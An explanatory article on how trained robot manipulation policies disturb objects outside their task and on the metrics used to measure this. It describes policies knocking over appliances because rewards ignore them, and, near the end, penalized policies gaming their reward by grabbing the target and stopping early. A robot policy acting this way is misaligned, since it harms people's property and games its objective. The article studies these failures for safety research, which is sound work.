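# How learned robot manipulation policies disturb objects that are not part of their task

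## What it means for a robot to disturb surrounding objects

Robot manipulation covers grasping, pushing, carrying and placing objects. Engineers increasingly train the programs that control such robots instead of writing out every movement by hand, and the trained programs often shove, topple or scatter things that have nothing to do with the job. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) shows a typical case, in which a simulated robot has to take a silver pot from a stove burner to the dining table of a simulated kitchen. On the way, its arm and body push a coffee maker and a toaster off the countertop, and the coffee maker is then pushed across the floor. The attempt still counts as a success because the robot delivers the pot, and the disturbance doesn't lower its score.

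The pot is the target object, which the robot is instructed to move or use. The coffee maker and the toaster are non-target objects, which are movable things in the scene that the robot is not instructed to move. A disturbance is a change in the position or orientation of a non-target object that the robot causes. Many papers use the term "distractors" instead, usually in a narrower sense. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for non-target objects that serve no purpose in the task. That excludes something like a chopping board that the robot works on but is not instructed to move, although dropping the board would still be a disturbance.

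### Policies, episodes and simulators

The kitchen exists only in a simulator, a program that tracks where everything in a scene is, computes how things move when something pushes them, and draws what the robot's camera would see. Ehsani, Han and colleagues (2021) built this simulator, *ManipulaTHOR*, by adding a robot arm to an existing collection of virtual rooms. Its physics engine moves objects realistically and passes forces along when the arm hits something. The hand is deliberately simplified to a sphere, and the robot can pick up any object that overlaps with it. Researchers accept such shortcuts because tests on real robots are expensive, sometimes dangerous and hard to repeat exactly, whereas ManipulaTHOR could run about 20 million training steps in a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

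A robot's policy is the trained program that decides what the robot does. In the kitchen task, the policy receives a depth image from the robot's viewpoint, in which each pixel holds a distance, and the coordinates of the place it has to reach next, first the pot and then the spot on the table. From these it computes a probability for each action on a fixed list: drive forward, turn, shift the hand, tilt the camera, grasp, or declare the job finished. The software draws one action according to those probabilities, the simulator computes the result, and the policy receives a new image. This loop repeats for at most 200 steps in this task, and the whole run is called an episode.

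The policy has to infer the positions of surrounding objects, such as a toaster or a coffee maker, from the current image and whatever it has retained from earlier ones, so the arm may well hit something that the camera isn't pointing at.

### Learning from reward and learning from demonstrations

Ni and colleagues trained their robot by reinforcement learning. The policy practises the task over and over, collects a numerical reward at each step, and training shifts it towards whatever earned more. The reward that Ehsani and colleagues designed for the task is short enough to write out:

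$$r_t = 10\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{success}} + 5\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{pickup}} + \Delta^{o}_{\text{arm}} + \Delta^{\text{goal}}_{o}$$

The robot gets 10 points for completing the task and 5 for picking up the target. The last two terms measure how the distances from arm to target and from target to goal have changed since the previous step, so the robot also earns a little for making progress. Every term is about the arm, the target or the goal, and none involves the toaster.

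Training can favor disturbing objects rather than merely ignore the disturbance, because it rewards finishing sooner. It maximizes a discounted sum, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. Measured from the start, a reward of ten points is worth about 4.5 at step 80 and about 4.0 at step 90. A ten-step detour around a toaster therefore lowers the policy's discounted reward by nearly half a point, while driving the arm straight through it lowers the reward only if the collision slows the robot down.

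*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If it gets reward only for moving the box, "it will probably knock over the vase" in its path. Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others, so the robot can cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

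The other main way to train a policy is imitation. People steer the robot through the task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and the commands. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy to assign high probability to the recorded command given the recorded observation. Nobody has to design a reward, which *Robotic Assistant* (2025) gives as a main attraction of learning from demonstrations. This avoids the problem of a reward that leaves out the toaster. If the demonstrators steered around the toaster, the training data contains at least some examples of avoiding it.

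Training on careful demonstrations gives only limited protection against disturbing nearby objects, because behaviour cloning penalizes departures from the recorded command without regard to their consequences. A two-centimetre error beside a wine glass is penalized as much as the same error in empty air. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that errors also compound, because an early mistake can bring the robot into a situation that the demonstrator rarely visited, where another mistake is more likely. Toppling a glass is likely to create such a situation, since careful demonstrators rarely topple glasses and the recordings will contain few examples of what to do next.

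A policy can also be trained by cloning first and then by reinforcement learning. According to *RL Token* (2026), cloning from large sets of demonstrations has become the dominant way to train general-purpose manipulation policies, but the quality and coverage of those demonstrations limit how well a policy can do on any one task. Practice by reinforcement learning can then find faster or more reliable strategies that no person demonstrated. A more precise grasp could leave nearby objects undisturbed, but a faster route may run into them if the reward doesn't account for them.

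Most recent general-purpose policies are vision-language-action (VLA) policies. Their developers start with a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text from the web, and train it further to output robot actions. A VLA policy takes in one or more camera images, a written instruction and readings such as the robot's joint angles, and it outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot can carry out the first few movements, take a new image and compute a new sequence. If a cup slides in the meantime, the policy has no information about it until the next image arrives. The instruction also doesn't mention most of the objects in the scene. For example, "put the mouse on the pad" names two objects but not the stapler between them. The pretrained model may well have learned that people dislike having things swept off their desks, but only experiments can show whether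 this affects the path of the arm.

### Contact, disturbance and displacement

What happened to the coffee maker was clearly unacceptable. Many other cases are harder to judge, and researchers use different criteria.

A robot can touch an object without moving it. Ni and colleagues point out that a robot can run into a wall and leave the scene unchanged. In gentler examples from *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot may press on the mattress when it retrieves something from a bed, or touch the table when it picks up a cup. A collision is unwanted contact, whether or not anything moves, and *Distracted Robot* counts any contact with a distractor as a collision. Even contact that moves nothing can do damage, for example when a robot leans hard on a cabinet door.

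A robot disturbs a surrounding object when it causes the object to move. Tipping a mug over on the spot counts, because the mug's orientation changes. The robot doesn't have to touch the object itself. The pot in its gripper can knock over a glass, or a toaster it moves can slide into the coffee maker. Detecting that the glass was disturbed requires comparing its position before and after, since the arm never made contact with it.

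Ni and colleagues studied disturbance rather than collision partly for practical reasons. A simulator already holds the position of every object, so comparing positions is easy, whereas detecting a collision requires measuring contact forces. They add that a policy that relies only on a camera has limited ability to learn about events that leave no visible trace, and that avoiding every collision is a stricter requirement than avoiding disturbance.

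Disturbances vary widely in size. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) object in *RoboPRO* that a yes-or-no contact flag does not distinguish a cup that the robot nudged by 2 millimetres from one that it swept off the table. A threshold on movement can separate the two, but someone has to choose the threshold.

Sometimes the robot moves a non-target object and then puts it back. Ni and colleagues compare positions only at the start and end of an episode, so a robot may shift a chair out of its way without penalty as long as the chair ends up where it began. They call such temporary displacement a practical necessity for some tasks. But this comparison treats a toaster that the robot lifted aside and replaced the same as one that it knocked to the floor and then put back. In a real kitchen, the second toaster may no longer work. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*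 (2020) classifies unwanted effects partly by whether the agent can reverse them. No agent can reverse breakage, however skilled it is, so putting an object back excuses moving it only if the object is undamaged.

Some disturbances are necessary for the task. In one ManipulaTHOR scene, a tomato is behind a bowl, and the robot must remove the bowl to reach the tomato. The instruction mentions only the tomato, so the bowl is a non-target object and moving it fits the definition of a disturbance, but a policy that refused to touch the bowl would fail. It matters whether the robot sets the bowl down nearby or sweeps it onto the floor, but a rule that counts every moved object treats these two outcomes alike.

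Whether a displacement is necessary also depends on the robot. A robot with a shorter arm has to move a bowl that a longer arm could reach over. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the scene alone which displacements were unavoidable.

### Why the success rate misses disturbance

The usual score for a manipulation policy is its success rate, the share of episodes that reach the task's goal. Li and colleagues write the goal test as a function $g$ that takes the state of the scene at the end of the episode, $s_T$, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In a simulator, that state includes everything in the scene, both the pot on the table and the coffee maker on the floor. But the task's designers choose which parts of the state $g$ checks, and for the kitchen task it checks only whether the pot is at its destination.

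Success tests for longer tasks check more conditions but can still miss disturbances to other objects. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, expresses each goal as a list of conditions, for example that the fridge is closed or that a jar is inside the cabinet. Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot loses no credit for dropping the chopping board or the knife on the floor while it slices vegetables. Because the test checks only the final state, it also misses much of what happens to the target object. A robot can drop a mug, pick it up again and put it where it belongs, and still receive full credit.

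Success rate reflects a disturbance only when it causes the robot to fail its task. For example, a falling bottle may land on the target or block the arm, or the robot may get tangled up with a chair until the episode runs out of steps. Success rate doesn't distinguish these failures from those caused by a bad grasp, and it doesn't count disturbances that don't prevent the robot from succeeding.

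Researchers have tolerated these disturbances for so long partly because they train robots in simulation. Ni and colleagues call the neglect understandable, since there is "no inherent cost in breaking virtual objects". They add that accurate collision detection takes a lot of computation, and speed is one of the main advantages of simulation. ManipulaTHOR, which simulates an arm and detailed physics, trained at about 300 frames per second. A navigation task with no arm and very rudimentary collision checks ran at roughly 800 on the same machine. Developers who want to train quickly therefore have a reason to simplify collisions.

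Scores that account for efficiency can make the problem worse. A popular one weights each success by path length, so that shorter routes score higher. Ni and colleagues warn that this may encourage collisions, because the robot would sometimes hit furniture by taking the shortest route.

When people ask for an object to be moved, they usually also expect the mover not to scratch the furniture or bump into anyone on the way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls such expectations "implicit safety constraints". People don't state these constraints to each other, and the goal tests of most manipulation benchmarks omit them too. A policy can therefore have a perfect success rate and still be unsafe to deploy, as Li and colleagues observe.

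## How disturbance is measured in simulation

Researchers who measure disturbance in a simulator have to decide which movements and contacts count against the robot. Most write a rule that gives each episode a second yes-or-no result, alongside task success. The rules differ enough that the same episode can pass one and fail another.

### Four rates from two yes-or-no results

Li and colleagues write $G^{(i)} = 1$ if episode $i$ reaches the task's goal, and $C^{(i)} = 1$ if at least one collision or disturbance occurs in it. Over $N$ episodes, the success rate (SR), the collision rate (CR) and the clean success rate (CSR) are:

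$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i G^{(i)}, \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C^{(i)}, \qquad \text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i G^{(i)}\left(1 - C^{(i)}\right)$$

The product in the last sum equals 1 only if the robot completes the task with no disturbance under the rule. Ni and colleagues call the resulting rate success rate without disturbance (SRwoD), and others call it hard success rate (h-SR or HSR). Dividing it by the success rate gives the clean share, the fraction of successes with no disturbance under the rule.

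Suppose a robot attempts a task 100 times, with these invented results:

| | Collision | No collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Failure | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The success rate is 60%, the collision rate 40%, the clean success rate 45% and the clean share 75%. Subtracting the clean success rate from the success rate leaves the 15% of episodes that succeeded with a collision. The collision rate is 40%, so the other 25% must be collisions in failed episodes. In symbols:

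$$\text{SR} - \text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i G^{(i)} C^{(i)}, \qquad \text{CR} - (\text{SR} - \text{CSR}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(1 - G^{(i)}\right) C^{(i)}$$

Separating collisions in successful episodes from those in failed ones is useful because the collision rate can rise when a policy succeeds less carefully or when it fails in more ways. Li and colleagues used this split to show that the extra collisions in their multi-step tasks all occurred in failed episodes.

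Readers can't work out the clean success rate from a paper that reports only the success rate (SR) and the collision rate (CR). If SR is 60% and CR is 40%, the clean success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if every collision happened in a successful episode, to 60%, if every collision happened in a failed one. In general, it lies between $\max(0, \text{SR} - \text{CR})$ and $\min(\text{SR}, 1 - \text{CR})$, which is often too wide a range to be useful.

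The clean share can also mislead when the success rate is low, because it leaves out failed episodes. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, one training method produced policies that mostly stopped early and succeeded in only 18% of episodes on average. These policies had a clean share of about 58%, the same as policies that succeeded in 80% of episodes.

All four rates depend on the rule that sets $C$.

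### Total displacement at the end of the episode

Ni and colleagues add up how far every object except the target is from its starting point when the episode ends:

$$d_T = \sum_{j \neq \text{target}} \left\lVert x_j(T) - x_j(0) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is the three-dimensional position of object $j$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. If the robot pushes a toaster into a coffee maker, the sum includes the distances for both objects. An episode is a clean success if the robot completes the task and $d_T$ is below about 1 cm.

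Because the threshold applies to the sum, it is stricter in cluttered scenes. Twelve objects that each shift by 1 mm exceed it, while a single glass that shifts by 9 mm does not. The sum also excludes rotation, so a mug that the arm spins in place adds nothing if its centre doesn't move. Distance also doesn't measure harm very well. A chair that slides half a metre across the floor adds far more to the sum than a full wine glass that tips over on the table.

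The choice of 1 cm strongly affects the results. Ni and colleagues plotted the clean success rate against the threshold. For their best policies trained to avoid disturbance, the rate was about 47% at 1 cm and around 80% at 1 m, which is close to the plain success rate. So in roughly a third of all episodes, these policies completed the task but displaced objects by a total of between 1 cm and 1 m. They also plotted the rate against the number of objects a policy was allowed to disturb, and it reached around 80% at two objects. These curves are more informative than any single rate in the literature on disturbance, but unfortunately later papers mostly went back to one threshold.

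The rule's allowance for objects that the robot puts back matters because the policies trained to avoid disturbance temporarily displaced something in about 5% of episodes.

The same paper contains a test that would catch such movements. For each action, Ni and colleagues check whether the total displacement has grown by at least about 0.001 m since the previous step:

$$c_{t+1} = \mathbb{I}\left(d_{t+1} - d_t \geq 0.001\,\text{m}\right)$$

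This signal is used to train the policy to predict disturbance, not for scoring. About 90% of actions during training cause no disturbance by this test. If the signal were used for scoring, it would count a chair as disturbed even if the robot pushed it aside and later returned it, but it would miss a push so slow that the chair moved less than a millimetre per step.

### Contact flags and contact counts

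The simplest alternative is to check for contact. Rasouli and colleagues' *Distracted Robot* counts any contact with a distractor as a collision, and an episode with even one collision is no longer a clean success. This measure needs no threshold, and a contact still counts if the robot puts the object back. It also gives a rough upper limit on how often the robot directly moves a distractor, since it can't do so without touching it.

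A collision rate based on contact includes many harmless touches. If the arm brushes a cereal box without moving it, the episode still counts as a collision. Rasouli and colleagues criticized this kind of metric the following year in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, pointing out that robots sometimes need to push things aside to reach a target and that one contact flag per episode gives no information about the consequences. Several of the same researchers at Huawei then worked on RoboPRO, where the rule for objects depends on movement instead of contact.

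This objection's point about necessary contact applies less to *Distracted Robot* than elsewhere. Rasouli and colleagues kept a minimum gap between objects, left space around the target and made sure the robot could reach it without rearranging the scene. A careful enough robot could in principle have avoided the distractors, so contact with them is at least a sign of imprecision.

Collisions can also happen because the policy misidentifies an object. In the same experiments, policies often picked up the wrong object, for example a screwdriver instead of a spoon. The rule counts this as a collision because the gripper touches a distractor, even though the policy may have moved accurately. Better obstacle avoidance wouldn't help with this. A collision rate that combines imprecise movement and misidentification is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports how often the robot reached for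 the wrong object.

A strict flag can also make policies hard to compare. Three of the five policies in *Distracted Robot* collided in 84% to 87% of episodes. One of them might brush a single box while another hits everything on the table, and their collision rates would still be similar.

*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) counts contacts instead of only flagging whether any occurred. For eight simulated two-arm tasks, such as lifting a tray or turning a valve, it reports the number of environment collisions per episode, meaning contacts with parts of the scene such as tables or walls. It separately counts slips, in which the gripper loses hold of an object, and contacts between the robot's own links. None of these counts measures how far a non-target object moved, and the definitions don't specify whether a long scrape is one collision or many.

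Collision counts are hard to interpret, even for human demonstrations. RoboEval reports that people steering the robot through the valve task averaged 6.38 environment collisions per episode, even though the figure includes only successful demonstrations. On the tray task the average was zero. Turning a valve requires close contact with a fixture, so a large part of the count may well come from the task rather than from clumsiness.

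Collision counts also depend on episode length. On the valve task, a VLA policy called π0.5 averaged 12.42 environment collisions per episode, about twice the human figure. But its episodes averaged about 528 steps, against 150 for the people, so it had a little over two collisions per 100 steps while they had about four. Neither the count nor the rate measures whether any of the contacts did harm.

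### Thresholds on movement and force

Li and colleagues tried to count only contact that matters. Their rule for RoboPRO combines two events:

$$C = \mathcal{E}_O \lor \mathcal{E}_F$$

The object event $\mathcal{E}_O$ occurs if any non-target object moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees). The furniture event $\mathcal{E}_F$ occurs if the robot exerts a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram, on fixed furniture. An episode counts as a collision if either event occurs ($\mathcal{E}_O \lor \mathcal{E}_F$). Li and colleagues also report a separate rate for each event, so a reader can tell a policy that moves other objects from one that presses on furniture.

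A harmless brush against a cereal box doesn't count as an object event. The furniture event covers a robot pushing hard against a shelf that doesn't move, which no displacement rule can detect. "Non-target" is also broader here than "distractor" is in *Distracted Robot*. Even in scenes with no distractors, 3% of episodes had an object event, because policies disturbed secondary objects involved in the task.

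The 1 cm threshold here applies to each object separately, rather than to the summed movement of all objects as in Ni and colleagues' rule. Twelve objects that each shift by 1 mm therefore don't count as a disturbance.

The rotation threshold is much stricter than the position threshold for anything that rolls. An object of radius $r$ that rolls through an angle $\theta$ travels a distance $r\theta$, so a pen with a radius of 4 mm reaches 0.1 radians after rolling 0.4 mm, and an orange with a radius of 4 cm reaches it after 4 mm. Only an object with a radius of 10 cm or more could roll a centimetre before the rotation threshold applied. The same threshold seems sensible for a tall bottle, which may be about to fall if it leans by 6 degrees. Li and colleagues chose the values empirically, but a single pair of thresholds for pens, oranges and bottles is bound to suit some of them badly.

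Li and colleagues don't specify how long a force must last to be "sustained". A short, hard knock could do more damage than a steady push and still not qualify. They also don't specify whether an object that moves and returns to its original position within an episode triggers the object event.

The rule excludes the 2 mm nudge that Li and colleagues criticized earlier contact flags for counting. But $C$ is still binary, so a cup that slides 1.1 cm counts the same as one that falls to the floor and breaks. Moving the threshold changes which nudges count, but the flag still can't distinguish a nudge above the threshold from a fall. To show that difference, a paper would have to report the size of the displacement or plot the rate at several thresholds.

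### Ending the episode at the first violation

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a list of constraints and counts an episode as a failure if it violates any of them. The simulator checks the constraints at every step and ends the episode at the first violation. A list might forbid the robot or a bowl from touching a perfume bottle, and limit the force of the gripper on a human hand. For the force limit, the software measures the force perpendicular to the contact surface at each side of the gripper and compares the larger value with a preset maximum.

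The constraint on contact between two objects detects when a bowl the robot is carrying hits the bottle, a collision that a check on the robot's own body would miss.

Checking for contact also makes sense because some obstacles in this benchmark move by themselves. For example, a simulated hand holding a bottle may slide back and forth or move in a circle. Comparing an obstacle's start and end positions would then flag a disturbance even if the robot stood still.

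The success rate under this rule is a clean success rate, at least for the objects and forces on the list. A reader who compares it with an ordinary success rate from another benchmark will underestimate the policy's ability to complete tasks. The ordinary rate can only be bounded, because nobody knows how the interrupted episodes would have continued. In a test with clutter on a table, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of episodes, and collisions ended another 2.7%. If collisions were the only violations, its ordinary success rate on the same episodes would have been between 58.0% and 60.7%. The range widens as collisions become more common, and could span 50 percentage points for a policy that collides in half its episodes.

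Ending an episode at the first collision doesn't change the collision rate, because an episode with several collisions counts only once anyway. But it hides what the first contact would have led to. A policy that lightly touches a bottle and recovers gets the same result as one that would have gone on to knock everything off the table. It also becomes impossible to compare collisions in successful and failed episodes, because every episode with a collision counts as a failure.

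This strictness is reasonable for some hazards, such as hitting a person's hand, where few people would care whether the robot then finished the task. It is harder to justify for a bottle that the arm barely touches. The rule also covers only listed objects, so the robot can knock over an unlisted one without penalty unless this spoils the task or involves a listed object.

### Extra credit for supporting objects

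Yes-or-no success is a poor fit for long household chores, because policies rarely complete all of a chore. BEHAVIOR-1K therefore gives partial credit through the Q-score, the fraction of a task's sub-goals that hold at the end. With $N$ sub-goals, and $g_i = 1$ if sub-goal $i$ holds:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Rasouli and colleagues modified this score in two steps. The safety Q-score, sQ, withdraws credit for a sub-goal if the robot treated the target object badly:

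$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i$$

The placement term $p_i$ is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle or a mug, ends up tilted more than 30 degrees from its original orientation. The handling term $h_i$ is 0 if the robot drops or mishandles a critical object, such as an electrical device, a fragile item, a full container or cooked food. Since $h_i$ depends on what happened during the episode, a robot that drops a mixer and then puts it in the right cabinet no longer gets credit for that mixer.

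The safety-enhanced Q-score, seQ, extends this to non-target objects. It adds $M$ sub-goals for supporting objects, which are things like a table or a chopping board that the robot has to work with but isn't asked to move:

$$seQ = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j}{N + M}$$

Each $s_j$ starts at 1 and stays there if the robot only touches the object. It becomes 0 if the robot's interaction with the object creates a hazard, for example by making it fall, or moves it more than 10 cm from its original position.

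Rasouli and colleagues work through an example in which the robot prepares a lunchbox. The task has six ordinary sub-goals, and the robot satisfies four of them without mishandling anything. There are two supporting objects. The box stays in place, so $s_1 = 1$, but the robot drops the chopping board on the floor, so $s_2 = 0$. The score is:

$$seQ = \frac{4 + 1}{6 + 2} = 0.625$$

The plain Q-score for the same episode is 4/6, or about 0.67. Comparing it with seQ understates the effect of dropping the board, because the two scores have different denominators. If the board had stayed on the counter, seQ would have been 6/8, or 0.75, so the drop lowered it by 0.125. Rasouli and colleagues also report the upper value, here 0.75, as seQ-Oracle, which assumes that every supporting object was left unharmed.

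Readers need that upper value because seQ gives credit for objects that the robot leaves alone. A robot that never moved would score 2/8, or 0.25, on the lunchbox task, assuming that none of the ordinary sub-goals held at the start. In the published results, a policy called Comet had a Q-score of 0 and a seQ of 0.182 on a meat-canning task, all of it from supporting objects. Across 20 tasks, the winner of the benchmark's 2025 challenge averaged 0.256 on Q and 0.356 on seQ, even though seQ was supposed to expose unsafe behaviour and Q does not measure it. The effect of disturbance appears only when seQ is compared with seQ-Oracle, which averaged 0.395.

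Another problem with averaging is that a fallen board lowers the score by $1/(N+M)$, so the same accident matters less in a task with more sub-goals. An unfinished sub-goal lowers the score by the same amount, so a robot can make up for the fallen board by packing one more item. Most people wouldn't treat the two as interchangeable, and would probably rather pack the last sandwich themselves than pick a chopping board up off the floor.

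Safety violations also have no effect on sQ when the sub-goal fails anyway, because its $g_i$ is already 0 and mishandling the object can't lower the score further. Rasouli and colleagues therefore report the average number of violations separately for target and non-target objects.

These measurements cover only objects in the task's description, partly to keep the computation simple and partly because the robot has some reason to be aware of those objects. This excludes much of the disturbance people would mind. In a task about carrying a pot to a table, a toaster on the way wouldn't count as a supporting object, so the robot could push it off the counter without losing any points.

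### One episode under five rules

An invented episode illustrates the differences. A robot has to take an apple from a bowl and put it on a plate. On the way, its arm touches a cereal box without moving it. As the gripper lifts the apple, it slides the bowl 3 cm across the table. The elbow then taps a fixed shelf with a force of 6 newtons before the robot puts the apple on the plate.

Measured by total displacement, this is a success with disturbance. The bowl adds 3 cm, which is over the 1 cm limit, and the box and the shelf add nothing.

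The contact rule in *Distracted Robot* also classifies the episode as a success with a collision, but because of the touch on the cereal box. Moving the bowl doesn't count, since the bowl serves a purpose in the task and so isn't a distractor.

RoboPRO's rule also counts the run as a success with a collision, because the bowl moved more than 1 cm. The touch on the box doesn't count because the box stayed still, and the tap on the shelf doesn't count because its force of 6 newtons is below the 10-newton limit.

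Under LIBERO-Safety's rule, the outcome depends on the list of constraints. If the list includes the cereal box, the episode ends in failure at the first touch, before the robot reaches the apple. If the list is empty, the episode counts as a success.

The robot gets full marks under seQ because the bowl, a supporting object, moved 3 cm, which is within the 10 cm allowance. With one ordinary sub-goal and one supporting object, the score is $(1+1)/(1+1) = 1$.

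Small changes to the episode reveal more differences between the rules. The table assumes that the cereal box is on the list of constraints and that the bowl is the only supporting object.

| Rule | Bowl slides 3 cm | Bowl slides 3 cm and the robot returns it | Bowl stays still | Bowl falls to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total displacement | Disturbed | Clean | Clean | Disturbed |
| Any contact with a distractor | Collision | Collision | Collision | Collision |
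| Movement or force threshold | Collision | Unclear | Clean | Collision |
| End at first violation | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Supporting objects (seQ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The contact rule and the early-termination rule give the same result in all four columns because the touch on the cereal box triggers both before anything happens to the bowl. Total displacement and the movement threshold do respond to the bowl, but they treat a 3 cm slide and a fall alike. Only seQ singles out the fall, the one outcome nearly everyone would call an accident. However, it tolerates many other disturbances, and a glass that slid 9 cm to the very edge of the table would pass.

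Papers count collisions differently, so their collision rates are not comparable, even for the same policy. A VLA policy called π0 collided in 84% of episodes in *Distracted Robot* and in 45% of the cluttered episodes in RoboPRO. Some of that gap probably comes from the counting rules, since *Distracted Robot* counts every touch and RoboPRO counts only larger movements and forces. But the scenes, tasks and training data also differed, and the effects of these differences can't be separated using the published rates alone. Recording every object's position and every contact force throughout a set of episodes, then applying both rules to the same recordings, would show how much the rules affect the collision rate.

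## Mobile robots trained by reinforcement learning

The simulated robot that pushed a toaster off the counter while fetching a pot was performing a task called ArmPointNav. Ehsani and colleagues introduced the task in 2021 with the ManipulaTHOR simulator, and Ni and colleagues soon used it to study how a robot can learn to leave other objects alone. They found that a penalty for moving those objects works only if the robot has learned the task first.

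### The task and the first baseline

Ehsani and colleagues built the task from 30 simulated kitchens and used 20 for training, five for tuning and five for testing. The robot practised with apples, bread, tomatoes, lettuces, pots and mugs. Potatoes, soap bottles, pans, eggs, spatulas and cups appeared only in tests.

At each step the robot takes one of 13 actions. It can drive forward 20 cm, turn 45 degrees left or right, move its hand 5 cm in any of six directions, raise or lower the arm by 7 cm, grasp, or declare that it is done. In their published code, Ehsani and colleagues count an episode as a failure unless the robot is at the goal when it declares that it is done. But the robot can also declare this elsewhere and end the episode early, which later caused a lot of trouble.

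These movements are large for a crowded kitchen. A single hand movement is five times the 1 cm of total displacement that Ni and colleagues allow in a clean success. The arm reaches about 63 cm, so if the robot turns with it fully extended, the hand sweeps an arc of roughly half a metre before the policy receives another image.

After 20 million training steps, the robot delivered novel objects in unfamiliar kitchens in 62.1% of episodes, and did so without disturbing other objects in 32.7%. Almost half of the successful deliveries disturbed something. Ni and colleagues later reran this baseline in a newer, more physically accurate version of the simulator, with smaller training batches. The robot then delivered the object in 61.7% of episodes, and did so without disturbing others in 29.8%.

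Ehsani and colleagues reported the clean success rate from the start, but their reward didn't include it, and some of their results suggest that the robot learned little about avoiding objects. In kitchens where it had trained, its success rate with novel objects rose to 74.6%, but its clean success rate stayed at 32.2%. Knowing the kitchen apparently helped the robot deliver objects but not avoid disturbing other things.

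They also trained a robot with no camera, which received only the relative positions of the target and the goal. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes with familiar kinds of object, compared with 68.7% for a robot with a depth camera. Of the successful episodes, about 55% were clean without the camera and 57% with it. A robot without a camera probably succeeds mostly when little is in its way, so comparing these percentages may understate how much the camera helped with avoidance.

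### Why the robot hit things

Ni and colleagues examined how their policies failed and found two causes besides the reward, which leaves out surrounding objects. The robot couldn't rotate its arm, so it had few ways of reaching around an obstacle. It also couldn't tilt its camera, so it might not see an object that its arm was pushing. They therefore added eight actions for rotating the arm and looking up or down.

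Without a penalty for disturbance, the extra actions had mixed effects. In the kitchens used for tuning, they lowered the plain policy's success from 73.7% to 66.8% and its clean success from 18.1% to 16.9%, presumably because 21 actions are harder to learn than 13. For policies that also learned to predict which actions would disturb something, they raised success from 70.0% to 72.9%, but clean success only from 16.3% to 17.0%. When these policies were also trained with the penalty, the extra actions raised success from 74.2% to 78.5% and clean success from 26.2% to 29.7%. The best policy almost always began an episode by tilting the camera down.

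The penalty made more difference than the choice of actions. With the original 13 actions, further training with the penalty raised the clean success rate of policies that learned to predict disturbance from 16.3% to 26.2%, although some of that gain may have come from the longer training.

### A penalty on displacement

The new reward subtracts a penalty whenever the robot moves non-target objects further from where they started:

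$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\,(d_t - d_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the original reward, $d_t$ is the total displacement of non-target objects at step $t$, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. If the robot moves an object back towards its starting position, $d_t$ falls and the robot regains some of the reward it lost.

Without discounting, the penalties over a whole episode add up to a charge on the final displacement, because everything in between cancels:

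$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda\,(d_t - d_{t-1}) = \lambda\,(d_T - d_0) = \lambda\,d_T$$

The last step holds because nothing has moved at the start, so $d_0 = 0$.

Ni and colleagues chose $\lambda = 15$ after trying several values in the tuning kitchens. If the robot leaves a toaster 20 cm from its original position, the robot loses 3 points, compared with the 10 it gets for completing the task and the 5 for picking up the target. A displacement of about 67 cm cancels the reward for completing the task. In early runs, policies trained without the penalty displaced objects by a total of about 60 to 70 cm per episode on average, which would have lost them 9 to 11 points.

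The penalty is much weaker for small displacements. For pushing a toaster 2 cm, it is only 0.3 points, although such a push rules out a clean success. The ten-step detour around the toaster lowers the return by nearly half a point because of discounting. A push at step 60 lowers it by less than that if the toaster moves less than about 5 cm, so the robot can get a higher return by nudging the toaster than by going around it. This may partly explain why even the best policies often completed the task with a displacement of more than 1 cm but less than a metre.

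Discounting also changes what the robot loses by moving something temporarily. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the penalties add up to:

$$\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t(d_t-d_{t-1}) = \lambda\left[\gamma^T d_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t d_t\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the penalty for the final displacement, and the second is a small penalty for every step that an object spends out of place. A robot that moves a chair half a metre at step 20 loses about 6.1 points if it leaves the chair there, but only about 1.1 if it puts the chair back at step 40. A policy can therefore score higher by moving a chair and putting it back than by giving up on the task, which fits the few episodes in which the trained policies put objects back.

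### Policies that stopped early

The simplest approach is to use the new reward from the first step of training. Ni and colleagues trained policies this way for 45 million simulated steps, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. They then tested the policies in kitchens and with objects not seen in training.

The policies succeeded in only 18.0% of episodes on average, and cleanly in 10.5%, far below the first baseline, which had no penalty. Sixteen of the 20 runs failed, typically because the robot learned to pick up the target and then end the episode.

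Suppose that carrying the target across the kitchen displaces other objects by 0.3 m on average, for a penalty of 4.5 points. Completing the task earns 10 points, so if we ignore discounting and the small rewards for progress, carrying the target is worthwhile only if the robot succeeds more than 45% of the time. Early in training it succeeds far less often, so it scores higher by picking up the target, which earns 5 points, and stopping. It then hardly ever practises carrying things, so it doesn't get better at it.

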